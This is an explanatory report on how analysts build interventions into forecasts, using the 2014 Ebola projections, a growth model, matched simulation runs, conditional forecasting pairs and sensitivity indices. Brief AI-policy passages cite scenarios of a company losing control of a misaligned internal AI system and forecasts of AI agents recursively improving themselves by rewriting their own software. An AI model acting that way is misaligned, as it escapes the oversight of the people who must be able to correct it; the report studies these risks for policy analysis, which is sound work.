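# How Interventions Change Forecast Trajectories, and When Acting Early Is Worth the Cost

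## Forecasts that depend on what people do

Forecasts differ in how much human action can change their outcomes. Astronomers can predict where the planets will be in a century because nothing people do will move them. The number of infections in an epidemic, an economy's carbon dioxide emissions and the capability of AI systems all depend on decisions that people have yet to make, and some of those people will read the forecast first. The National Academies' *Exploring the Future*, a chapter by a US scientific panel on sustainable development, lists this among the reasons why social systems are hard to predict, noting that people's preferences change partly because of what they learn from trying to look ahead. Analysts in public health, climate policy, disaster relief and AI policy have therefore developed ways to include possible actions in a forecast and to judge whether to act now, later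 or never.

In September 2014, during the West African Ebola epidemic, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after a correction for unreported cases. The study came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Two months later, the CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, said he did not think the projections would come to pass (Stobbe, 2014, *US official drops worst-case Ebola estimate*). By then, the World Health Organization had counted just over 14,000 cases in the whole epidemic.

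The figure of 550,000 was far too high as a prediction for January 2015, but Meltzer and colleagues had extrapolated the trend on the assumption that nobody added any interventions and that communities did not change their behaviour. They also modelled a scenario in which, by late December, about 70 percent of patients were in treatment units, or in a home or community setting with a lower risk of transmission. In that scenario the epidemic was almost over by 20 January. They added that the higher projections would become very unlikely if governments carried out their newly announced measures. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) describes the estimates as "a warning and a call to action".

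The forecast that assumed action was much closer to what happened. For Liberia, it gave 10,000 to 27,000 cases by 21 January, compared with the 8,500 to 24,000 that occurred, according to Frieden and Damon (2015), in *Ebola in West Africa*. This is CDC's account of its own model, and the close match doesn't show how many cases the response prevented, since nobody observed a Liberia without it. Frieden and Damon also credit the worst-case figures with helping to prompt the international response. Other factors may also have slowed the epidemic. Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014), in *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, found some evidence of slowing growth in Liberia by the end of October, and in the simulations of *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic*, the average number of people each patient infected there fell well below one from mid-October. Those simulations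 combine public health measures and people's own caution into one quantity, the density of contacts, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

An official who had only the figure of 550,000 in September 2014 would have known that the situation was grave, but not whether more treatment units would help. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They write that a decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether a particular course of action would change that chance. (Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, under the direction and review of researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, but this point is logical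 and doesn't depend on data.) They recommend asking for *conditional forecasts*, which are forecasts of an outcome given that some action or event occurs. The official needs at least two of these, one with the action and one without, to see how much difference the action is expected to make.

### The terms

A *trajectory* is the path of a quantity over time in one possible future, such as the width of a damp patch on a bedroom ceiling from week to week. A *scenario* is a coherent set of assumptions that produces one trajectory or a family of them, such as "a wet winter, and a roof that leaks a little more each month." Presenting a scenario does not imply that it is the likeliest one.

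The *baseline* is the trajectory against which the owners of the house compare a repair. It has to include what they already do. If they run a dehumidifier, the baseline is how the patch would develop with the dehumidifier running, and a comparison with a house that has none would overstate the repair's benefit. CDC's baseline for Ebola also included existing measures. In its scenarios, 10 percent of patients were in treatment units and 8 percent in safer home or community settings before the modellers added anything, so the projection "without additional interventions" still included some. Baselines also go out of date. CDC later revised its projections in *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases*, reasoning that changes in the course of the epidemic made updates a necessary part of planning the response.

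An *intervention* is any deliberate action that may change the trajectory. A *mitigation* is an intervention meant to reduce harm, such as mending a roof, and a *manipulation* is an intervention with any other purpose. For example, a roofer may spray the tiles with a hose to find a leak, and a dishonest roofer may loosen a tile to win the repair job. An analyst who raises the growth rate in a model to see how much the result changes is running a test, like the roofer with the hose.

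Suppose the owners agree to call a roofer once the patch is wider than a dinner plate. The width is their *indicator*, a quantity they watch for signs of which trajectory they are on. The agreement is a *trigger*, a rule set in advance to take a particular action when the indicator reaches a certain value.

If the owners are unsure only about the rainfall, and have decades of weather records, they face ordinary risk and can work with probabilities. If one of them blames the roof and the other a leaking pipe, and neither can say how likely each is, they face *deep uncertainty*, meaning that the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes, such as when one owner cares about the stain and the other about the bill.

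### Levers, uncertainties and outcomes

Before running a model, it helps to sort its contents by who controls them. Lempert and colleagues at RAND used a scheme called XLRM for this, which separates exogenous uncertainties (X), policy levers (L), relationships (R) and measures (M). XLRM sorts the Ebola projection as follows.

| Element | Meaning | In the Ebola projection |
|---|---|---|
| Levers (L) | What the decision-maker controls | The share of patients in treatment units or safer settings, and the date from which it rises |
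| Uncertainties (X) | What the decision-maker does not control but may matter | Spontaneous changes in burial practice or in contact with the ill, movement across borders, the share of cases that go unreported |
| Relationships (R) | How levers and uncertainties together produce outcomes | The length of the incubation and infectious periods, and the risk of transmission in each setting |
| Measures (M) | The outcomes by which people rank one future against another | Total cases, daily cases at the peak, hospital beds in use |

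Their own study was about economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. The levers were near-term strategies, such as "Stay the Course" and "Crash Effort", and the uncertainties included the growth rate of the world economy. They wanted strategies that do reasonably well across many possible futures, an approach known as robust decision-making.

Whether an item is an uncertainty or a lever depends on whose decision it is. In September 2014, the arrival of foreign troops to build treatment units was an uncertainty for a Liberian health official but a lever for the US government. This is one reason the same forecast can be useful to one reader but not another. An investor who only wants to know what will happen can put a probability on the American response and average over it. The US government cannot sensibly do that, because it is trying to decide what that response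 will be. The relationships are often in dispute too, and under deep uncertainty an analyst may have to use several versions of them throughout the analysis.

### A small model of growing harm

A single formula is enough to show most of what happens when an intervention meets a growing problem. Let harm grow in proportion to its own size:

X(t) = X0·exp(rt)

Here X(t) is the level of harm at time t, such as the number of new infections that week, and X0 is its level at the start. The growth rate is r, and exp(a) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power a. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by r.

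Now someone intervenes at time s, and from then on the growth rate is lower by an amount k. Harm grows at rate r for a period of length s, and at rate r − k for the rest of the time up to the horizon T, the date at which the analyst reads off the result. Multiplying the two stretches of growth together gives X0·exp(rs)·exp((r − k)(T − s)), which simplifies to

X(T) = X0·exp(rT − k(T − s))

The term k(T − s) is the whole contribution of the intervention: its strength multiplied by the time it has had to work.

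An outbreak that starts at 100 new infections a week and grows at r = 0.25 per week doubles about every 19 days, close to the 20 days that Meltzer and colleagues found for Liberia and Sierra Leone combined. Without an intervention, new infections reach 100·exp(0.25 × 20), or about 14,840 a week, by week 20. If an intervention in week 8 lowers the growth rate by k = 0.15, the exponent falls by 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 over the remaining 12 weeks, from 5 to 3.2, and new infections reach only about 2,450 a week. They are still growing at a rate of 0.10 per week, and would fall only if k were larger than r.

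The intervention cut the final level to about a sixth of the baseline. That fraction is exp(−k(T − s)), which doesn't depend on X0 or r, so an analyst who knows k and s can calculate the proportional effect without knowing how fast the problem was growing. The absolute effect, here about 12,390 fewer infections in week 20, depends heavily on the growth rate.

With the same numbers, a forecaster who gives the intervention even odds would average the two futures and expect a level of about 8,650 in week 20, which occurs in neither.

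In the XLRM scheme, r is an uncertainty, s is a lever and X(T) is the measure. The strength k is partly a lever and partly an uncertainty, because the decision-maker chooses how hard to intervene but not how well the intervention works.

The model assumes that the disease never runs short of people to infect. It also assumes that the intervention takes full effect the moment it begins, whereas in one of CDC's scenarios the share of patients in treatment units climbed from 10 to 70 percent over 90 days. The most dangerous simplification is that r stays constant for the whole forecast. Meltzer and colleagues found that reported cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days, which puts r between about 0.24 and 0.32 per week. Starting from the roughly 6,000 Liberian cases they expected by 30 September, 16 weeks of growth gives about 290,000 cases at the slower rate and more than a million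 at the faster rate. They suggested that projections of about three months might be more appropriate than longer ones.

Even so, the formula is good enough to state the two questions that the rest of this subject deals with: how much an intervention changes the path, and when it is worth its cost. In the example, intervening in week 8 reduces infections in week 20 by 12,390. If each infection does $1,000 of damage, the intervention is worth up to about $12.4 million for week 20 alone, and more if earlier weeks are counted. This estimate assumes that r and k are known. A decision-maker in week 8 may know neither, and could learn more about both by waiting, but infections would keep doubling in the meantime.

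### Where the tools came from

Disputes over early computer models of the world did much to shape the tools for the first question. World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), simulated population, industry, food, resources and pollution over a century, and its runs tended to end in collapse. According to Lempert and colleagues, critics replied that rising prices would lead people to use less of a scarce resource or find substitutes, and that societies often act to correct problems they see coming. They were objecting to what this report calls the baseline. The National Academies list among the lessons of these early models the role of *sensitivity analysis*, the study of how much a result changes when its inputs or assumptions change. They also describe how modellers moved from unconditional predictions towards conditional answers to "what if" questions.

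In early scenario planning, Herman Kahn, then at RAND, combined quantitative forecasts with accounts written as if by people living in the future. He called these accounts scenarios, a term he reportedly borrowed from Hollywood. Efforts to get experts to agree on one future had a poor record. Lempert and colleagues cite a 1964 panel that got seven of its eight specific projections for the year 2000 wrong. The best-known success claimed for scenarios is Shell's. The company is said to have coped better with the fall in oil prices in the early 1980s because its managers had already considered the possibility. This account comes from Peter Schwartz, himself a scenario planner, and it is hard to know how Shell would have fared without scenarios.

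The second question belongs more to economics. In formal decision analysis, which took shape in the 1960s, the analyst weights each option's possible consequences by their likelihood and picks the option with the best average. Applying this method to climate policy clarified the trade-off between early and delayed action. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible choices. They showed that if better information is on its way, an analysis that ignores the chance to learn will undervalue keeping the choice open. The amount it misses became known as option value.

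## Putting an intervention into a forecast

Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because forecasts do not show how decisions affect outcomes. They recommend conditional forecasts. To make one, an analyst needs two trajectories that differ only in the intervention and its consequences. Most mistakes come from comparing trajectories that also differ in something else, such as luck or how dangerous the world was to begin with.

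### Specifying the intervention

Putting an intervention into a forecast starts with a baseline and a list of the policies it already contains. The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, left UK policy interventions out of *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) so that departments could test their own proposals against the scenarios. It built five scenarios by combining six uncertainties, including how fast AI improves, how widely people use it and how far nations cooperate. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and most harms stay contained. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks. The Office gives no likelihoods, and the scenarios assume that the UK government does not intervene, so their bleaker passages are not predictions.

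The scenarios leave out only British policy, however, and in "Augmented Growth" international standards already keep most AI systems secure. An official testing a British plan to promote such standards would first have to remove them from the scenario, or the plan would seem to add nothing. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has the same problem. It consists of five scenarios, each with two endings, and is also meant for testing policies. In one ending, the US, the EU and China ban the open publication of large AI models after a wave of cyberattacks. An analyst testing such a ban would have to rewrite that ending before using it as the baseline.

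Next, the analyst must specify which part of the model the intervention changes. In the model of growing harm, closing schools during an outbreak would lower the growth rate r. Isolating half of today's cases would halve the level once but leave r unchanged, so infections would grow just as fast from a lower start. A drug that halves the death rate would change only the harm from each infection. CDC's Ebola modellers changed one of the causes of r. They moved patients in the model into safer settings, where the lower risk of transmission slowed growth.

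The remaining settings are when the intervention starts, how strong it is, how long it takes to have an effect, how fully people comply, how long it lasts, and what happens afterwards. These can matter as much as the choice of intervention. The table uses the example outbreak again, where an intervention in week 8 lowers the growth rate from 0.25 to 0.10 per week. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

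| Assumption | Reduction in the exponent | New infections in week 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 14,840 |
| Full effect from week 8 to week 20 | 0.15 × 12 = 1.80 | 2,450 |
| The effect begins two weeks late | 0.15 × 10 = 1.50 | 3,310 |
| Only 70 percent of people comply | 0.7 × 0.15 × 10 = 1.05 | 5,190 |
| The intervention ends in week 16 | 0.7 × 0.15 × 6 = 0.63 | 7,900 |
| Growth then runs 0.05 above its old rate for four weeks | 0.63 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.43 | 9,650 |

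The intervention now prevents about 5,200 infections in week 20 instead of 12,400, though none of the individual changes is extreme. The compliance row probably still overstates the intervention's effect, since it assumes that people who ignore the measure spread the disease no more than anyone else. It also ignores any change in behaviour once people know the measure is coming.

The last row shows a *rebound*, a period after the intervention when growth runs faster than it would have without the intervention, for example because people catch up on visits they had put off. Even with no rebound, the outbreak goes back to growing at 0.25 per week in week 16. The intervention has taken 0.63 off the exponent, so at that rate the outbreak follows its old path about two and a half weeks late. With the rebound, the delay shrinks to 1.7 weeks. In this model a temporary measure can only delay the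 outbreak, and anyone modelling a pause in AI development has to decide how much catch-up growth would follow it.

### Running both paths with the same luck

Many disease models simulate each person separately and use random numbers to decide who infects whom, so two runs differ even under the same policy. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, point out that a purely beneficial measure such as a new vaccine can therefore appear to increase disease. Such a measure can actually increase disease through long chains of knock-on effects, but comparing runs that use different random numbers makes this look more common than it is.

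If X is the number of cases in the run without the intervention and Y the number in the run with it, the variance of the difference between them is

Var(Y − X) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2·Cov(X, Y)

The covariance is zero when the runs are independent. When both runs share the same random draws, a run that goes badly without the intervention tends to go badly with it too, so the covariance is positive and much of the noise cancels. Suppose case numbers have a standard deviation of 1,000 in both sets of runs and the intervention prevents 200 cases on average. With independent runs, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1,414, and estimating the effect with a standard error of 50 takes 800 pairs. If the paired runs have a correlation of 0.95, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 316 and 40 pairs are enough. Klein and colleagues found that matching cut the number of runs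 more than tenfold in some of their applications.

Modellers usually try to match chance events across the two runs by starting both from the same seed, the number that fixes the whole sequence of random draws. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) shows how this can fail, using a model of infections on a single day. Two people each have a 50 percent risk of infection, and a vaccine cuts the first person's risk to 25 percent. The program takes the next number in the sequence for each event, and a person is infected if the number is below their risk. The sequence begins 0.40, 0.30, 0.80.

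Without the vaccine, the first person draws 0.40 and falls ill. The program then uses 0.30 to set the length of that person's incubation period, and the second person draws 0.80 and stays well. With the vaccine, the first person draws 0.40 and stays well. The program has no incubation period to set, so the second person draws 0.30 and falls ill. The vaccine seems to have made the second person ill, although nothing in the model connects the two people.

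The remedy is to attach each random number to a named event, such as "infection, second person", instead of to a place in the sequence. The modeller then has to decide what counts as the same event in both runs. If a policy sends a different nurse to a patient's appointment, the random number could be attached to the appointment or to that pair of nurse and patient. Buffalo and colleagues regard this choice as a substantive assumption that software can't settle. Unmatched numbers don't bias the average effect over many runs, but more runs are needed to estimate it precisely, and any claim about which particular infections the vaccine prevented is meaningless.

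Uncertain inputs should also match across the two paths. An analyst who thinks that r lies between 0.24 and 0.32 should run both paths at 0.24 and both again at 0.32, never one path at each. Even a matched pair shows only the effect that follows from the model's assumptions. If the modeller enters a reduction of 0.15, more runs won't show whether closing schools really slows growth by that much.

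### Seeing and doing

In a simulation, the analyst can impose a policy, but real governments adopt policies for reasons that often affect the outcome too. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on a proposal to choose policies with the help of betting markets, uses vitamin D to illustrate the problem. People with high vitamin D levels die less often, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself might lower the risk of death a little.

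P(Y | X) is the probability of outcome Y in the cases where X happens, while P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone makes X happen. The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models. Buffalo and colleagues describe the operation as replacing the equation that normally determines X with a fixed value and leaving all the other equations and the chance events as they were. For example, if governments normally adopt a policy in response to danger, the operation sets the policy regardless of the danger.

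Imagine 200 possible worlds, 100 calm and 100 dangerous. Governments adopt a safety policy in 10 of the calm worlds and 80 of the dangerous ones.

| | Worlds with the policy | Disasters among them | Worlds without the policy | Disasters among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 18 (20%) |
| Dangerous | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| All | 90 | 33 (37%) | 110 | 30 (27%) |

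The policy lowers the risk in both calm and dangerous worlds. Yet disasters occur in 37 percent of the worlds with the policy and 27 percent of those without it, because most of the worlds with it were already dangerous. Imposing the policy everywhere would lead to disaster in 10 of the 100 calm worlds and 40 of the 100 dangerous ones, or 25 percent overall. Forbidding it everywhere would lead to disaster in 20 calm worlds and 60 dangerous ones, or 40 percent overall. So the policy cuts the risk by 15 percentage points, even though it appears to add 10 in the bottom row.

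The error can also go the other way. If the governments that adopt the policy are also more competent in general, the analyst will credit the policy with the effects of their competence. Comparing like with like, row by row, removes the error, but only if the analyst knows which differences between worlds matter and can observe them.

### Paired questions for forecasters

Where no trusted model exists, an analyst can ask people to forecast both halves of the comparison. A *conditional pair* consists of two questions, such as "How likely is a disaster if the policy passes?" and "How likely is it if the policy does not pass?" The forecasting platform Metaculus scores only the question whose condition comes true, so nobody learns how good the other answer was. Dynomight's more basic objection, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, is that a conditional market, where people bet on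 such questions, provides conditional probabilities, which are not causal effects. In the 200 worlds, an excellent forecaster would correctly answer 37 percent and 27 percent to the two questions.

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, tried the method on AI policy in a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. Aldred (2023) describes the design in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a lasting pause in AI development to human extinction. They worked with experts to rank the developments that would push the world towards each scenario, and wrote questions about the twenty or so most important. Some questions were about how likely a policy was, depending on whether an earlier event had occurred, and others were about how likely a final outcome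 was, depending on whether governments or AI companies had acted. About 20 experienced forecasters and subject specialists took part, but on average only five or six answered each question.

One pair concerned limits on the computing power that developers may use. The participants' median probability that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 68 percent with the limits and 51 percent without them. (Aldred's footnote doesn't say which figure is which, but his main text says that participants expected the limits to increase the number.) Participants reasoned that the limits would stop the leading companies from pulling ahead on computing power. The definition of the forefront may also contribute, because a developer counted if its training run used computing power within a factor of ten of the run that produced transformative AI. Holding back the leaders therefore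 brings others into the count even if no new company appears. The participants who discussed this thought that the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh any harm from having more competitors.

These numbers are rough. The same workshop's median estimate for the number of developers at the forefront of transformative AI was 4, with an upper quartile of 7, which is hard to reconcile with a 51 percent chance of more than ten in 2030. Metaculus advises readers to treat the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience".

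In another set of answers, participants estimated whether AI agents would recursively improve themselves by rewriting the software around the language model that drives them. They gave this a 90 percent chance if no policy stopped models from calling themselves through their own API, and a 67 percent chance if such a policy existed. They gave the policy a 7 percent chance of being adopted by 2027. Weighting the two forecasts by the chance of adoption gives about 88 percent, a figure that does not show the 23-point drop under the policy.

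But the participants also gave a 5 percent chance to a package of API restrictions and export controls on models, and put self-improvement at 60 percent under the package. If these medians form one consistent set of probabilities, five of every seven worlds with API restrictions also have export controls. For the average over all seven to be 67 percent, the probability of self-improvement under API restrictions alone would have to be about 85 percent. Most of the 23-point drop would then come from worlds that also have export controls. Medians from five or six people are too rough for a calculation this precise, but the same problem arises in other forecasts, because a forecaster who imagines a world in which a law has passed also imagines whatever usually comes with it.

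The workshop produced some evidence that limits are more likely in dangerous circumstances. Participants put the chance of US limits on computing power by 2025 at 30 percent if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and at 10 percent otherwise. The 200 worlds have the same pattern, which would make the limits look worse than they are. But participants explained the 68 percent by describing what the limits would do, so they may have been answering the causal question anyway. A question writer can reduce the ambiguity by giving both questions in the pair the same background, for instance by asking about a law that passes, or narrowly fails, in a year without any catastrophe.

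Conditional pairs show which policies informed people think matter, and roughly how much, on questions with no data. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining forecasting with scenario planning, as AI Pathways did, but they expect that governments will rarely do this unless senior officials tell them to.

### Testing a policy in a written scenario

A probability alone doesn't show how a policy would work. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project (which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*) challenges anyone with a policy proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone in the story has already taken the actions that best serve their interests.

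The AI Futures Project uses legal liability for AI developers as an example. In *AI 2027*, a leading American company uses a powerful AI system internally to speed up its research, without knowing whether the system shares its aims, while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company can carry on and risk losing control of the system, or stop and give up its lead. A liability law might have prevented some risky products earlier, but it does little to change this choice. Supporters of liability could reply that they are worried about criminals misusing AI, in which case courts could still make companies pay. The AI Futures Project accepts this reply. Both sides can then see that they disagree about which scenario is more plausible.

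For a policy meant to help only a little, the group suggests adding it to the writer's default story of the future. If the ending stays the same, the writer should look for a scenario in which the policy does matter, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to change the default story to reach it. The amount of change is useful to report because each extra change is a difference between the two paths that the policy did not cause.

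Writing the story can also expose missing preparations. The group wanted its next scenario to include an agreement between the US and China to pause AI development before either had AI that could outperform human programmers. While writing it, they noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop the technology.

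A story can't show how large or likely an effect is, and its writer controls everything that happens. The AI Futures Project warns that people tend to overrate the likelihood of events they have imagined in detail. It thinks a proposal needs a good scenario, but that having one doesn't prove the proposal is good. One reader objected in a comment that a story in which every country follows its incentives may mislead, because national leaders often act on ego or whim. The group answers that writers may let people act against their interests, as long as they explain why.

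### Searching through many policies

Writing stories by hand is slow, and policies can be combined in many ways. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used a language model to do the writing. They studied three harms that generative AI might cause through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For each harm, they had three short stories set in the United States about five years ahead and a list of actions proposed by members of the public, such as "news publishers should fact check all stories". The list for political manipulation had 31 actions, which can be combined in just over two billion (2^31) ways.

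The procedure for testing a combination had four steps.

1. A language model rewrote the stories as if those actions were in force.
2. A model rated the old and new versions for the severity of the harm and the number of people affected, each on a five-point scale. The researchers had adjusted its instructions until its ratings resembled those of ordinary readers.
3. The program computed a score, F = αM − βC + γD. M is the fall in the ratings, C is the cost as judged by the researchers acting as an expert panel, and D is how much the public wanted the actions. The user chooses the weights α, β and γ.
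4. A genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly recombines the best-scoring sets and makes small random changes to them, produced new combinations to try.

The results depended heavily on the weights. When only harm counted, the search chose 11 actions on average and severity fell by 1.76 points. With equal weights, it usually chose a single action, and severity still fell by 1.28 points. In two thirds of the runs that ignored cost, the search picked actions that the panel considered legally or technically unworkable.

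One action therefore achieved nearly three quarters of the reduction that eleven did. Perhaps the first measure really does produce most of the benefit. But a language model asked to include a new policy in a story may write a happier story whatever the policy is. Researchers could test this by inserting a policy that can't work, like the placebo in a vaccine trial, and seeing whether the ratings still fall.

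Barnett and colleagues state that they measured perceived, not actual, harm reduction. On a test set, their model's severity ratings correlated at 0.79 with those of human readers. In an earlier and broader set of ratings, individual readers hardly agreed with one another, so the model imitates an average opinion that few people may hold. Nobody has yet tried the method with policymakers. The researchers propose it as a cheap way, at $60 to $180 per search, to find candidates for proper evaluation, including randomised trials where possible.

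## Measuring which assumptions the outcome depends on

In the example outbreak, new infections in week 20 ranged from 2,450 to 9,650, depending on what the analyst assumed about delay, compliance and rebound. Sensitivity analysis shows which of these assumptions matter most. Changing them one after another can't show this reliably, because the effect of each change depends on the changes before it. For example, a fall from full to 70 percent compliance reduces the intervention's effect on the exponent by 0.54 if the intervention works from week 8, but by only 0.45 if it starts working two weeks late.

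### Changing one input at a time

The usual method is to change one input at a time, hold the others at their usual values, and note how far the result moves. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of work on valuing investments that a company can delay or alter, calls this the simplest and most common approach. Analysts often draw the results as a tornado diagram, a stack of horizontal bars with the longest at the top.

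A bar drawn between the results for an input's low and high values doesn't show any bends in between. Varying the input across its whole range reveals bends and thresholds, as *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) points out. But neither method shows the effect of changing two inputs together.

Suppose the planned response to the outbreak is weak and late, lowering the growth rate by only 0.01 from week 18. The model then gives about 14,550 new infections in week 20. Raising that reduction to 0.15 while still starting in week 18 prevents about 3,550 of them. Starting in week 8 with the reduction still at 0.01 prevents about 1,380. Doing both prevents about 12,100, far more than the sum of the separate effects (about 4,900), because the stronger measure has ten more weeks to work. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

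Changing one input at a time also leaves most combinations of inputs untried. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a paper on a battery model, repeats a geometric argument by Andrea Saltelli and colleagues. If each input is an axis, the possible combinations fill a box, and the combinations tried all lie on a cross through its centre. The cross fits inside the largest ball that the box can hold. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that covers 79 percent of the box, but with ten inputs it covers about 0.25 percent, and the cross is a tiny part of the ball.

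### Screening many inputs

*Global* methods vary all the inputs across their whole ranges. One that needs relatively few model runs, published by the statistician Max Morris in 1991, still changes one input at a time but does so from many starting points. The analyst picks a random combination of input values, changes one of them by a set step and records the change in the result. The analyst then changes a second input from this new point, and continues until every input has changed once. The whole sequence is repeated from other random combinations, typically ten to fifty times.

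Each input now has a list of effects. The average size of these effects, ignoring their signs, shows how much the input matters. Their spread shows whether the effect changes depending on the input values, either because the output responds nonlinearly to that input or because the input interacts with others. Morris's method doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

In the model of growing harm, the logarithm of the final level is

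ln X(T) = ln X0 + rT − k(T − s)

A hospital planner might expect r to be between 0.20 and 0.30 per week and k between 0.05 and 0.25, and think the government will act between week 4 and week 16. With T = 20, raising r from the bottom of its range to the top always adds 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 to the logarithm, so the effects of r have no spread. Raising k across its range subtracts 3.2 if the government acts in week 4 but only 0.8 if it acts in week 16. Delaying the start from week 4 to week 16 adds 3.0 if the measure is strong (k = 0.25) and 0.6 if it is weak (k = 0.05).

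For each path, the method needs one more run than the model has inputs, so 20 paths through a model with 33 inputs take 680 runs. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) recommends the method for screening, which means finding the inputs that an analyst can safely ignore. Ranking the remaining inputs requires a method that uses more computation.

### Dividing up the variance

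The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol proposed dividing the variance of the result among the inputs. If Y is the result and X_i is one of the inputs, the *first-order index* of X_i is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | X_i] is the average result for a given value of X_i while the other inputs vary. If that average changes a lot as X_i changes, the index is high. The index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of X_i.

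The *total index* also counts the interactions that X_i takes part in. Writing X_~i for all the inputs except X_i, it is

S_Ti = E[Var(Y | X_~i)] / Var(Y)

The total index of X_i is the share of the outcome's variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every input except X_i. If it is zero, the analyst can fix X_i anywhere in its range without changing the outcome. A low first-order index doesn't justify fixing X_i, because X_i may still matter in combination with other inputs.

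For most models there is no exact formula for the indices, so analysts estimate them by sampling:

1. Draw N random combinations of the inputs and call this list A. Draw another N independently and call it B.
2. For each input, make a copy of A in which that input alone takes its values from the matching rows of B.
3. Run the model on A, on B and on every copy. With d inputs, this takes N(d + 2) runs.
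4. Compare matching rows. A row in A and its copy differ only in the chosen input, so half the average squared difference between their results, divided by the variance of Y, estimates the total index. A row in B and the same row of the copy have only the chosen input in common, so the covariance of their results, divided by the variance of Y, estimates the first-order index.

Matching the rows works like using the same random draws in two policy runs. With N = 1,000, the analysis takes 5,000 runs for the planner's three inputs and 35,000 for a model with 33 inputs. When each run is slow, analysts often fit a quick approximation to the model and analyse that instead, but the indices are then only as accurate as the approximation.

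The planner's model is simple enough to work out exactly. The table assumes that the three inputs are independent and that every value in each range is equally likely.

| Input | Range | Average size of Morris effect | Spread (standard deviation) | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate r | 0.20 to 0.30 | 2.0 | 0 | 34% | 34% |
| Strength k | 0.05 to 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.69 | 34% | 38% |
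| Start s | Week 4 to week 16 | 1.8 | 0.69 | 28% | 32% |

The first-order indices add up to 96 percent. The remaining 4 percent comes from the interaction between strength and start, which counts towards the total index of each.

The indices depend on the inputs' ranges as much as on the model. If the planner halved the range of r, its contribution to the variance would fall to a quarter of its former size. An input fixed at a single value has an index of zero, even if that value is a bad guess.

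### The outcome, the effect and the choice

An analyst can ask at least three different questions about a forecast's inputs: which ones drive the outcome, which ones drive the difference an intervention makes, and which ones, if changed, would reverse the choice between interventions. The answers can differ, so the inputs that drive the outcome may not be the ones that decide what to do.

Take a forecast for week 10 of an outbreak, with an intervention in week 4. Suppose r and k are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance of the logarithm of new infections in week 10 is

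10² × 0.1² + 6² × 0.1² = 1.00 + 0.36 = 1.36

The growth rate accounts for 74 percent of this and the strength of the intervention for 26 percent. An official might conclude that the growth rate most needs studying.

However, the intervention's proportional effect, here exp(−6k), doesn't depend on r, so all the uncertainty about the fraction of infections prevented comes from k. To find this by simulation, the analyst would use matched runs with and without the intervention and calculate sensitivity indices for the ratio of the two results rather than for either result alone.

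If the intervention starts in week 1 instead, it has nine weeks to work. The contribution of k to the variance rises from 0.36 to 9² × 0.1² = 0.81, while r still contributes 1.00, so the total variance rises to 1.81. The share from k rises from 26 to 45 percent. Acting earlier therefore makes the outcome depend more on how well the intervention works, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the growth rate.

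The answer also depends on how the analyst measures the effect. Unlike the fraction of infections prevented, the number prevented depends on r as well as k. If k is 0.15 and the intervention starts in week 4, an error of 0.01 in r changes the number prevented in week 10 by about 10 percent, and the same error in k changes it by about 4 percent.

Even for a single outcome, the indices depend on the scale on which it is measured and the date. If r and k are normally distributed and the analyst measures infections instead of their logarithm, the first-order indices become 59 percent for r and 15 percent for k, and their interaction accounts for the other 26 percent. For the logarithm, with the intervention still in week 4, r's share falls from 96 percent in week 5 to 61 percent by week 20.

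These results also depend on the inputs being independent. Suppose faster outbreaks are easier to slow, with a correlation of 0.5 between r and k. The variance in week 10 then falls from 1.36 to 0.76, because a high growth rate tends to come with a strong effect. The variance also no longer splits cleanly into a part for each input, so the usual indices can't be read simply as each input's share.

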